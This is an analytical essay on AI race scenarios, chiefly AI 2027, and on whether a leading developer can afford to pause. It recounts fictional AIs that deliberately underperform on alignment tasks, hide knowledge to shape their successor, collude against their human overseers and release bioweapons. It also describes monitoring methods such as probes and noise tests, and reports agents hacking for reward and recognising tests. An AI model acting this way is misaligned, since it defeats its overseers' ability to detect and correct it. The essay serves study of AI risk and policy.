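# Narrow leads and the cost of pausing in AI race scenarios

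## The argument that only a leader with time to spare can stop

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states each try to build the most capable artificial intelligence before the others do. Scenarios about such a race, usually one between the United States and China, repeatedly lead to the same decision about whether to pause. The leading developer finds signs that its newest system is misaligned, meaning that it has aims or behaviour its developers did not intend. Some staff want to stop and find the fault, but a rival is a few months behind and still working, so stopping may give away the lead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story built around that choice.

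A few months matter more here than in most industries because many of these writers expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a loop in which each AI helps to build a better one, and the quality and supply of chips may improve as well. The loop could end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production before they change much.

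The usual measure of the speed-up is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. At a multiplier of 10, a developer makes as much progress in three months as human researchers alone would make in two and a half years.

### Five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The leader's system may be misaligned.
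2. Fixing the fault takes months.
3. The rival will not stop in the meantime.
4. The rival would overtake a leader that stopped for longer than its lead.
5. For the leader, falling behind is worse than going on with the suspect system.

So the leader should not pause for longer than its lead. A developer that is two months ahead can spend at most two months on the repair, even if the repair needs longer.

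Premises 3 to 5 produce the cap, and the first two explain why a leader would reach it. The argument supports pressing on only if the repair takes longer than the lead and a partial repair is worth too little. If the repair takes three months and the lead is nine months, the argument allows the pause.

The first premise is only a claim about what may be true. Developers train these systems by rewarding behaviour, but Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so it remains unclear why a system behaves as it does. They cite August 2026 reports that OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face as evidence that systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They add that the most advanced systems can often tell when somebody is testing them, so a clean test result is only weak reassurance. But the uncertainty also counts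 against pausing, because a leader that pauses is certain to lose time over a fault that perhaps nobody has yet proved.

It is hard to say how long a repair will take before anyone has diagnosed the fault, and the "months" of premise 2 are partly a convention of the scenarios. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the general reason to expect some delay: each stage of development needs its own safety work, which takes time even if AI systems do most of it. A developer's safety cost, often called the alignment tax, is the capability, time or money it gives up to make a system safer.

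Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned whether developers have to give anything up to make AI safe. He was commenting on *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where much of this argument began. Brundage suggested that safety and capability might support each other if AI came to depend on long and frequent interaction with people. That is plausible for everyday reliability, but it helps less with a system that works against its developers, because someone still has to discover that it does.

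The scenarios assume more about premise 3 than anyone has shown. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that actors associated with the US have created and promoted almost all of the narrative of such a race. They also warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if the narrative takes hold. But the premise doesn't require a race, because a rival that continues its work as before will pass a leader that pauses for long enough.

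Premise 4 is more complicated than the plain arithmetic it resembles, because it depends on what a lead is. The next part of the argument has to address this.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5. People usually support it with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a technological advantage large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world depends on who reaches it first. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* divides the case for racing China into premises, the first of which is that an AI technology with this effect is possible.

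Premise 5 compares two bad outcomes, and either could be worse. If continuing carries a one-in-five chance that humans permanently lose control of the system, the premise holds only for a leader that would rather take that chance than come second. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that some officials would accept a double-digit risk of this kind. *Superintelligence 28* contains the objection that a developer that spends nothing on safety may win the race but end up with a world that is worth nothing. The premise could still hold because the rival's system may be misaligned too, so the danger would remain if the leader stopped and a less careful rival continued.

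The main views in the debate part company over these steps:

- People who say that the leader cannot afford to stop reject none of the five, though some of them play down the first by calling the evidence of misalignment inconclusive.
- Aschenbrenner accepts all five and treats the lead as something policy can lengthen. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it to get safety right.
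- Critics who think a few months too short to be of use want to make premise 3 false, by an agreement under which both sides stop. Rendall and colleagues, who favour cooperation on safety, also dispute premise 5, since the winner of a careless race may lose control of what it has built.
- Those who think a lead of months matters little reject premise 5 on other grounds. Rendall and colleagues report James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and the view of others that espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

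### What counts as stopping

A pause, strictly speaking, is a temporary halt to making systems more capable, usually to work on safety. Pacing slows capability progress without halting it. A release delay holds a finished model back from the public while development continues.

A pause, a slowdown and a release delay sacrifice very different amounts of research, though people often treat them as the same. At a steady rate of progress, a six-month pause loses six months of research, and six months at half speed loses three. A release delay may lose none. In *AI 2027*, the leading company withholds a model called Agent-2 from the public but keeps using it to speed up its own work. This looks like restraint to outsiders, but it doesn't shorten the company's lead.

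A developer is "burning the lead" when it deliberately spends some or all of its lead on safety work. Bostrom's later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to do this, based on the interests of people alive now. Under many of its assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AI that does most mental work as well as a competent human) and then pause briefly before full deployment. The paper also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. In a race, a developer can follow this plan on its own only if it still has a lead when it reaches artificial general intelligence.

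### Lead, lag and catch-up time

The leader's lead, or the rival's lag, is the number of calendar months since the leader had the capability that the rival has now. Catch-up time is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stopped now. The lag depends on the leader's past progress, whereas catch-up time depends on how fast the rival will advance. The two are equal if both sides advance at the same steady speed, but they can differ considerably if research is accelerating.

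In a hypothetical race, the leader was four months ago where the rival is today. Its progress multiplier has since been 2, 4, 6 and 12 in successive months, so it has made as much progress as ordinary human research would in 24 months. The rival is four months behind, but if the leader stops now, the rival has 24 months of ordinary progress to make up.

| What the rival does | Its progress multiplier | Catch-up time |
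|---|---|---|
| Repeats the leader's path | 2, 4, 6, then 12 | 4 months |
| Lacks the compute to speed up | 3 throughout | 8 months |
| Picks up the leader's methods and starts at the leader's latest speed | 12 throughout | 2 months |

Compute is the computing power for training and running AI systems. A rival short of compute can run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments, so its catch-up time can be longer than its lag.

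The two-month case is an example of fast-following, in which a trailing developer makes progress with little effort by using the leader's work, through published ideas, data, copied outputs or theft. One method is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The most drastic method is stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that steals them can catch up to that model in the time it takes to transfer the files and get them running.

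Much of the talk about pausing skips all this and relies on a subtraction:

lead left = lead − pause

If a pause simply uses up a lead, a leader six months ahead that pauses for four months is still two months ahead, while a leader two months ahead that pauses for six ends up four months behind. This subtraction is a reasonable first estimate, but it treats the number of months a rival is behind as the time the rival would need to catch up, and the two can differ.

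In the invented case, the leader pauses for three months. If the rival repeats the leader's path, it needs one more month to draw level when the pause ends, which matches the subtraction of three months from four. The rival is still four months behind by the calendar, because the leader reached the rival's new position one month before the pause and then stood still for three, but the time it needs to catch up has shrunk to one month. The rival with too little compute still needs five months to draw level after the same pause. The fast follower has already been in front for a month when the leader starts work again.

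The subtraction therefore depends on the assumption that the rival makes the same progress as quickly as the leader did, and that its speed does not change because the leader has stopped. A follower that relies on the leader's published ideas and copied outputs might well slow down once there is nothing new to copy. Only evidence about real developers can show how far the assumption holds.

### From Bostrom to the scenarios

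Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence*. He asked whether one project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future, and argued that the answer depends largely on how long its lead is and how long the takeoff lasts. The takeoff is the passage from human-level to strongly superhuman AI. If it lasts days or weeks and the nearest competitor is months behind, the first project finishes before the next begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time.

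To gauge likely leads, he looked at six technologies that the Cold War superpowers competed to develop. By his very approximate count, the second power trailed the first by 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, four on launching satellites, one on launching humans, four on intercontinental missiles, and 60 on missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. Six cases are weak evidence for that, and in all of them the follower had to build the hardware for itself.

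One of his examples shows why a lead of a fixed number of months can change in value. Two projects are six months apart and the takeoff lasts a year, so their takeoffs overlap, but the leader could still dominate. Suppose it takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, the point after which the system itself contributes most of its further improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader then reaches superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

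Bostrom acknowledged that imitation works against the leader, but he added that a follower who falls too far behind may be unable to absorb what the leader is doing.

*Superintelligence 28* summarises an argument from another chapter of the book: when several projects are close together and the first stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Researchers have since tested this claim in formal race models. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in ai development*, added that openness about source code could tighten the competition and so make it more likely that winning is incompatible with any safety method that causes delay. When the lead is close to zero, the leader can pause for almost no time without losing it.

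Others doubted that a lead would result in domination. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would give a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued for a lower bar in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which AI Impacts published. If the future resembles the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough for a decisive advantage. Those figures imply that about thirty years would have been enough at the original pace. Kokotajlo concedes that no country had such a lead over all the others, because several nations were always near the front and kept one another in check.

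Kokotajlo later wrote *AI 2027* with four co-authors. One of them, Scott Alexander, assumes an American lead of three months in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He compares superintelligence to the early American monopoly on nuclear weapons. He argues that whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it at once, and that a rival expecting to come second has an incentive to do something drastic beforehand, perhaps to bomb data centres. Subtracting the length of a pause from the lead ignores that possibility, because it assumes that the rival spends the pause doing research. In *AI 2027*, the safety team asks to shelve the newest model, and the company's leaders hesitate because the Chinese developer is only two months behind.

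## How AI 2027 sizes the lead and prices the pause

*AI 2027* is the fullest worked example of this decision because it quantifies the gap between the two sides and follows both choices to the end. The leader is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, stands in for firms such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. The authors drew on trends, expert feedback and about 25 tabletop exercises. They consider the forecast through the end of 2026 much better grounded than what follows, and say the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster. The pause falls in that later period, so its numbers are careful guesses.

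### A lead of six months shrinks to two

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind in late 2025. By the middle of 2026, DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for a long time and so had something as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out. They therefore measure a lead by what developers have in-house, and release dates can understate that lead.

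China first responds by pooling its researchers and almost half of its AI compute in a collective led by DeepCent. But DeepCent keeps falling behind on algorithms because its weaker models give its researchers less help. So in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms three times as fast as it could without AI. They copy the file in fragments from about 25 servers, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

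DeepCent needs longer to make good use of what it has stolen. OpenBrain still has twice its compute, and DeepCent's chips are of lower average quality and of mixed types, which makes them hard to run together. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that Agent-2 itself fixes most of the problems with running the chips in about a month, but that DeepCent is still short of compute.

The theft makes DeepCent, a Chinese company, OpenBrain's closest rival. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors release systems close to what it had in January, so they are roughly six months behind. In August, DeepCent is two months behind. A four-month pause would therefore leave OpenBrain ahead of its American competitors but behind DeepCent.

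For August, *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a progress multiplier of 25 and 20% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent a multiplier of 10 and 10% of the compute. American companies together hold 70%. The multiplier applies only to improvements in algorithms, which account for about half of ordinary AI progress. The other half comes from compute, which grows at its normal rate. OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 in June, which is consistent with DeepCent being two months behind. By August the United States has caught the last Chinese spy and tightened its controls on chip exports, and *AI 2027* forecasts that the gap will widen.

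### The evidence against Agent-4

By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which speeds up the company's research about 50-fold. OpenBrain expects Agent-4 to design the next system, Agent-5, but Agent-4 secretly plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4's own aims.

The first sign of trouble comes when Agent-3, an older model, tests Agent-4 and finds that copies with random noise added do better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been doing those tasks badly on purpose. OpenBrain also uses probes, which detect concepts in a model's internal activity, and they find the concepts of deception and AI takeover while Agent-4 is doing unrelated work.

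The safety team also has a more indirect argument. It deliberately trained some models to be hostile, and they stayed hostile through later training while OpenBrain's methods failed to detect it. This is good evidence that OpenBrain would miss a scheming model, but it doesn't show that Agent-4 is one.

Others at the company reply that the probes often raise false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure data centre with Agent-3 monitoring it. The second reply is weaker because Agent-4 is much more capable than Agent-3 and already runs the company's cybersecurity.

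Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming. In that case the leader would have no particular reason to stop, and the size of its lead would not affect the decision.

In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. They say that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They say a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, the chief executive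 proposes giving Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring while the project continues at almost full speed.

Nobody in this debate estimates how long a repair would take, or asks how much of the two-month lead a short pause would use up. In one ending of *AI 2027* the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members changing their minds would reverse the decision.

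### What the slowdown costs

OpenBrain keeps working throughout the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. It first locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times the expertise it had before. The researchers isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 and question each one about its earlier research, and the copies contradict one another. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of neural networks, and had hidden this knowledge to use it in shaping its successor. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

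The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English. It is still misaligned, but anyone who reads its reasoning can see it plotting. Switching to the safer model slows research considerably. Agent-4 could speed up research 70 times by then, while Safer-1 barely reaches 20. OpenBrain now makes 20 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in a month, instead of 70.

Safer-1's thoughts are readable, but it is still misaligned. The researchers use it to try out many training methods, reading its thoughts each time to see what aims it has picked up. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned, and roughly as capable as the October version of Agent-4. OpenBrain has therefore taken about three months to regain its earlier capability, which sets it back as much as a three-month pause would have, even though work continued throughout. Superintelligence arrives in April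 2028, compared with December 2027 in the race ending.

The repair takes three months and OpenBrain's lead is only two, so by December OpenBrain and DeepCent have systems of similar capability. The argument for pressing on was about exactly this case, and the committee ignores it. But the lead was so short partly because Agent-2's weights were stolen. If OpenBrain had kept them safe and DeepCent had stayed six months behind, OpenBrain might have stayed ahead throughout the same repair.

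### Why DeepCent catches up so soon

AI 2027 doesn't give DeepCent's catch-up time, but its figures allow a rough calculation. In August OpenBrain is two months ahead with a multiplier of 25, so its lead contains at most 50 months of ordinary research. The true figure must be lower, since the multiplier was only 10 in June. If it rose steadily, the lead contains about 35 months. A rival that stayed at 10 would need five months to cover 50 months of research, or three and a half to cover 35.

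By the October vote, the same two-month lead represents much more research. OpenBrain worked at 25 times ordinary speed in August and 50 times in September, so it did what would ordinarily take 75 months. DeepCent would need seven and a half months to match that at its August speed, but in *AI 2027* it catches up in about two months.

The main reason is that DeepCent speeds up as well. Its multiplier is 10 in August 2027 and 150 in February 2028. The scenario gives no figures for the months between, but growth at a constant rate would put it at about 25 in October and 60 in December.

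| DeepCent's multiplier | Time to cover 50 months of research, starting in August | Time to cover 75 months of research, starting in October |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 5 months | 7.5 months |
| Grows steadily from 10 in August to 150 in February | 2.6 months | 1.9 months |

If growth is steady, the calculation gives a date close to the scenario's own. Simple subtraction works here because DeepCent is in effect repeating OpenBrain's path two months later.

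OpenBrain also makes it easier for DeepCent to catch up by falling back to a weaker system. In December OpenBrain has a system better than Safer-1 but probably not yet as good as October's Agent-4, so DeepCent can catch up with OpenBrain before matching Agent-4.

It is harder to see how DeepCent keeps up this pace. In August, AI 2027 puts DeepCent's progress at half OpenBrain's speed, mainly because DeepCent lacks compute, and nothing later in the story removes the shortage. More theft can't explain the pace, because the United States has caught the last spy and DeepCent now has to train its own models. American cyberattacks are also slowing DeepCent by about 25% in December. Diminishing returns might be part of the answer, since OpenBrain is already approaching the limits of Agent-4's design in September, and a leader close to a limit is easier to catch. But AI 2027 doesn't use this to explain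 why DeepCent draws level.

AI 2027 may overstate how much of its lead OpenBrain would lose by slowing down. If a lack of compute had kept slowing DeepCent as much as it did in August, OpenBrain could have finished Safer-2 in January and still been ahead.

### Compute wins the lead back

By November, OpenBrain has started to worry about its lead. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the US government powers over private industry for national defence, to close the advanced AI projects of the five leading American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, it doesn't get the full American share of 70% because the rest is in small scattered clusters, in critical use, or too hard to gather and secure.

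Compute matters more at this stage than it did earlier. DeepSeek could once make up for a shortage of chips with the ideas of brilliant researchers, but in the winter of 2027 AI systems do all the AI research on both sides, so the side with more chips has the advantage. OpenBrain has lost the two-month lead it had at the vote, but *AI 2027* credits its compute advantage with putting it back in front. By February 2028 its Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent-1.

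Some of the recovery has other causes. American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40% in February. Safer-3 is also less transparent than the two models before it, although the researchers think the case for its safety is good enough, so OpenBrain has given up some of the transparency it slowed down to gain. The jump is still very large. Safer-2 was about as good as an Agent-4 that could speed up research by a factor of 70, so OpenBrain's multiplier nearly triples within a month or so.

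The rescue also depends on the rival chief executives' cooperation. They accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they get a share of control over the merged project. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that if the executives resisted, the seizure would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". Without this much cooperation at home, a leader has only its own compute and its months of lead.

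OpenBrain uses little of its regained lead for safety. In February, Safer-3 sets out the government's options, including a deal with China that would allow more time for caution, and the President chooses to race. In April, some of the staff are unsure whether Safer-4, the first superintelligence, is aligned, and they beg for more time. The company continues because DeepCent is close behind, the same argument that failed in October.

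DeepCent has the same problem. It suspects its own model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick fix that fails. The result, DeepCent-2, is willing to betray China. In July 2028 it secretly negotiates with Safer-4, which reports the talks to the White House. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to strength, and the American side gets most of them. In this ending, the lead gets the American side a larger share of the settlement, but Safer-4's loyalty to the people who built it matters far more.

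### What the lead buys if nobody stops

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes to Agent-4 and the warning signs disappear, but the fault remains. By November, Agent-4 has built Agent-5 to serve its own interests. A month or so of racing has widened OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent from about two months to three.

That stronger position does create an opportunity to pause. The Chinese leadership fears that the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow it, and its own safety experts have frightened it with arguments that AI may be misaligned. It offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. The treaty would make premise 3 of the argument for pressing on false, since China would stop too, and on terms that suit the United States. OpenBrain's leadership argues to the President that they shouldn't stop when they are winning, and he agrees.

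The lead does not help the United States after that. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart are both misaligned, and they make a deal at the expense of the humans on both sides. They design a joint successor, which releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone.

AI 2027 assumes that Agent-4 is misaligned and that the fixes fail, so this ending can't show how likely such a disaster is. But it does show how the value of the lead depends on whether Agent-4 is misaligned. If the fixes had worked, the same three months might have given the United States a commanding position.

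### Doubts about the story

*AI 2027* states that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation. The authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the same starting point and wrote what they thought would most likely leave humans in control. They think slowing down was the better choice at the vote, but they don't endorse many of the other decisions in either ending, and they promised to set out their own policy in later work.

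The slowdown ending can be criticized for needing too much luck. Someone has to catch Agent-4, and its isolated copies have to contradict one another. The rival companies have to give up their projects, the new training method has to work within three months, and China, which considers going to war in December if it can't get a mutual slowdown, has to hold back. Even if these five events were independent and each had an 80% chance, all five would happen only about a third of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland partly concede this. They found this ending harder to write because they had to get to a good outcome from a difficult situation.

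Some readers also doubt that there would be a single front-runner. Companies regularly overtake one another with new models, and these readers think an American government is unlikely to declare one firm the winner and hand it the others' data centres. If they are right, an American competitor a few weeks behind OpenBrain would pass it within weeks of a pause, long before DeepCent could. Companies nearly level with OpenBrain would also have less reason to accept token payments for their compute, so the rescue would be harder to arrange. But the committee feared losing the lead to China, and the United States could still be ahead of China after OpenBrain had stopped, with another American company in first place.

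AI 2027's pace has not held up as a central forecast. When it was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were already somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median date for a superhuman coder (an AI that can do all the coding work of the best company engineer) a year and a half later, though they still regarded 2027 as a serious possibility.

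Later dates don't change how the lead compares with the repair time, but weaker AI systems would. OpenBrain finishes its repair in three months only because AIs do most of the intellectual work. Hundreds of the best human researchers would need many years to do it without AI. A developer that found the fault while its AI systems were less capable would therefore probably need more than three months, and a two-month lead would cover even less of the repair.

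## The view that the leader cannot afford to stop

Some people in Washington make the same argument as the committee members in *AI 2027* who vote to continue. In June 2026, David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's "AI czar" and still co-chairs his council on science and technology, argued against a regulator that would approve AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." While he was czar, he had put the lead at three to six months, and Alexandra Alper of Reuters reported him giving the same warning against regulation. His advice stayed the same as his estimate grew, although a country nine months ahead can pause for longer without falling behind than a country three months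 ahead.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down to let safety work catch up. Trump answered that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium the same day "because China will overlap us", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," as reported in The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI* also quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

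Company leaders have argued this for years. In 2023 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed a six-month pause because he thought it would benefit only China (Fortune, 2023). The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that no rule should delay the release of American models by even a month, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *CEO da Meta rejeita apelos para desacelerar o desenvolvimento da IA* (2026).

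Many of these statements are about government rules, and some are only about releases. Delaying a release doesn't necessarily shorten the lead, though the developer may lose customers and so have less money for compute. These statements alone are not enough to support the case against pausing development itself.

### The reasoning

The rival will not stop just because the leader has. Sacks made this point in July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American systems in blind tests of front-end coding. He wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Some Chinese statements seem to support him. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, said China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance. But a country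 that rejects American dominance might still accept a slowdown that binds both sides. Transformer also points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's fullest statement of its AI strategy, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

By November the US and Chinese governments were at least talking. Bessent announced a dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred word for AI, and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed that at least minimal guardrails were a good thing but hadn't discussed definitions, as HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reported. None of this commits either country to slow down. But the claim that China won't pause is still an untested prediction, because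 the US has not adopted a moratorium that China could match or refuse.

The next step in the argument is that a careful leader is safer than a careless successor. Bessent told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. That remark concerns what the winner would do with a system it controls, but good intentions don't help much with controlling the system in the first place. The leader may well have better monitoring and more safety researchers than the rival. But its reputation for care rests partly on a willingness to stop when something looks wrong, and under this argument it should not stop.

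Sacks said there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe and that he was open to seeing some. A leader will rarely have proof when it has to decide. In *AI 2027*, the probes that detect deception in Agent-4 often raise false alarms, and a company that stopped at every alarm would soon lose its lead. But if a system is good at hiding its aims, proof may never appear. Anyone who requires proof before stopping has in effect decided to continue whatever the system is like.

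Finally, a leader that loses its lead may not regain it. In an intelligence explosion, whoever is in front can use their better systems to move further ahead. Bessent fears China "pulling away", which is worse than China drawing level. *AI 2027* illustrates the milder case in its slowdown ending, where OpenBrain loses its lead but regains it because it has more compute. This step of the argument is therefore strongest if the rival has as much compute as the leader, or if it overtakes too late for the leader to recover.

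Some people who make the argument have also backed policies that could shorten the lead. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes that Sacks, as czar, pushed to loosen restrictions on the chipmaker Nvidia's sales abroad, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called China "nanoseconds behind" while asking to sell it more chips. Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. 80,000 Hours also notes his stakes in AI companies, which he says ethics officials cleared. Calls for a pause can also be self-interested. In 2023 the investor Vinod Khosla told Fortune that he "80%" suspected Elon Musk of calling for one so that his own companies could catch up. These interests don't show whether the argument is right, but they are a reason to check the numbers people use when debating it.

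### Those who doubt the danger and those who accept it

Sacks mostly doubts the danger. He spoke of a "moral panic", though he also said Anthropic's Mythos model was at the level of a cyber weapon. He worries about what people could do with such a model, so to him it matters a great deal who gets it first. Trump said in September that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". A month later he told a rally that AI can become "too 'super'" and that people need to keep an eye on it, as 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI* reported. His policy didn't change. At the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November he called AI "almost completely good" and said he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*.

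In September, Zuckerberg rejected calls for an industry slowdown for reasons that had little to do with China. He argued that users won't want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for harm, so each developer already has reason to slow down when safety requires it (Mathur 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He cited Meta, which held back its Muse model for several months without asking competitors to do the same.

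Johnson and Sacks also leave room for voluntary restraint. "If they want to slow it down, they should," Johnson said of the companies, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Sacks told AI leaders that they could agree not to build superintelligence. This fits poorly with the claim that a slowdown lets China win the race, because if all the companies slowed down together, as Amodei wanted, the national lead would shrink just as it would under a moratorium. It makes more sense if only one company slows down, since another American company could then keep the country ahead.

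Others accept the danger but still think stopping alone is worse. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international way to slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they said "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single company from slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company helped shape the petition's wording. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei also concedes that Chinese projects could move ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. These people would welcome a joint slowdown, which Trump and Zuckerberg reject. Johnson objects only to a government-imposed one.

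Axios calls the AI companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by continuing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stopped. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disputes the comparison. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying that the situation is so dangerous that stopping is rational even for one company, and that each company that stops makes it easier for the next. Irving adds that this depends on how great the danger is, so it isn't true by definition. In August 2026 Mowshowitz was not yet ready to agree, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. He thinks that at some point the downsides of continuing outweigh those of stopping, even if both are real.

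### Putting the choice in numbers

A comparison of expected values shows where that point lies. Give a safe win for the leader the value 1, and a catastrophe in which humans permanently lose control the value 0. A safe win for the rival has the value v, somewhere between 0 and 1 for someone who would rather live under the rival than suffer the catastrophe. The rest are chances:

- g is the chance of catastrophe if the leader goes on.
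- k is the chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses and keeps its lead.
- r is the chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses and loses its lead.
- q is the chance that the pause loses the lead.

If we assume for simplicity that a leader who goes on wins the race, then:

value of going on = 1 − g

value of pausing = (1 − q)(1 − k) + q(1 − r)v

The leader should go on if the expected value of going on is higher than that of pausing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe win for the leader is worth 1, a safe win for its Chinese rival is worth 0.3, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Going on carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.80. Pausing carries a 50% chance of losing the lead. The chance of catastrophe is then 5% if the leader stays ahead and 30% if the rival, which is less careful, wins. The expected value of pausing is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.58,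 so the leader should go on.

| Invented case | Going on | Pausing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.80 | 0.58 | Go on |
| A safe rival win is worth nothing (v = 0) | 0.80 | 0.48 | Go on |
| Going on carries a 50% risk (g = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.58 | Pause |
| The pause has only a 10% chance of losing the lead (q = 0.1) | 0.80 | 0.88 | Pause |
| The same 10% chance, but the pause cuts the risk only to 18% (k = 0.18) | 0.80 | 0.76 | Go on |

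With the other starting numbers fixed, stopping becomes the better choice when the risk of going on, g, rises above 42%, or when the chance of losing the lead falls below about 20%. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the petition, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, a figure he calls very approximate. His estimate covers the whole future of AI rather than one company's decision, but a leader who used it for g would find the two choices almost equally good.

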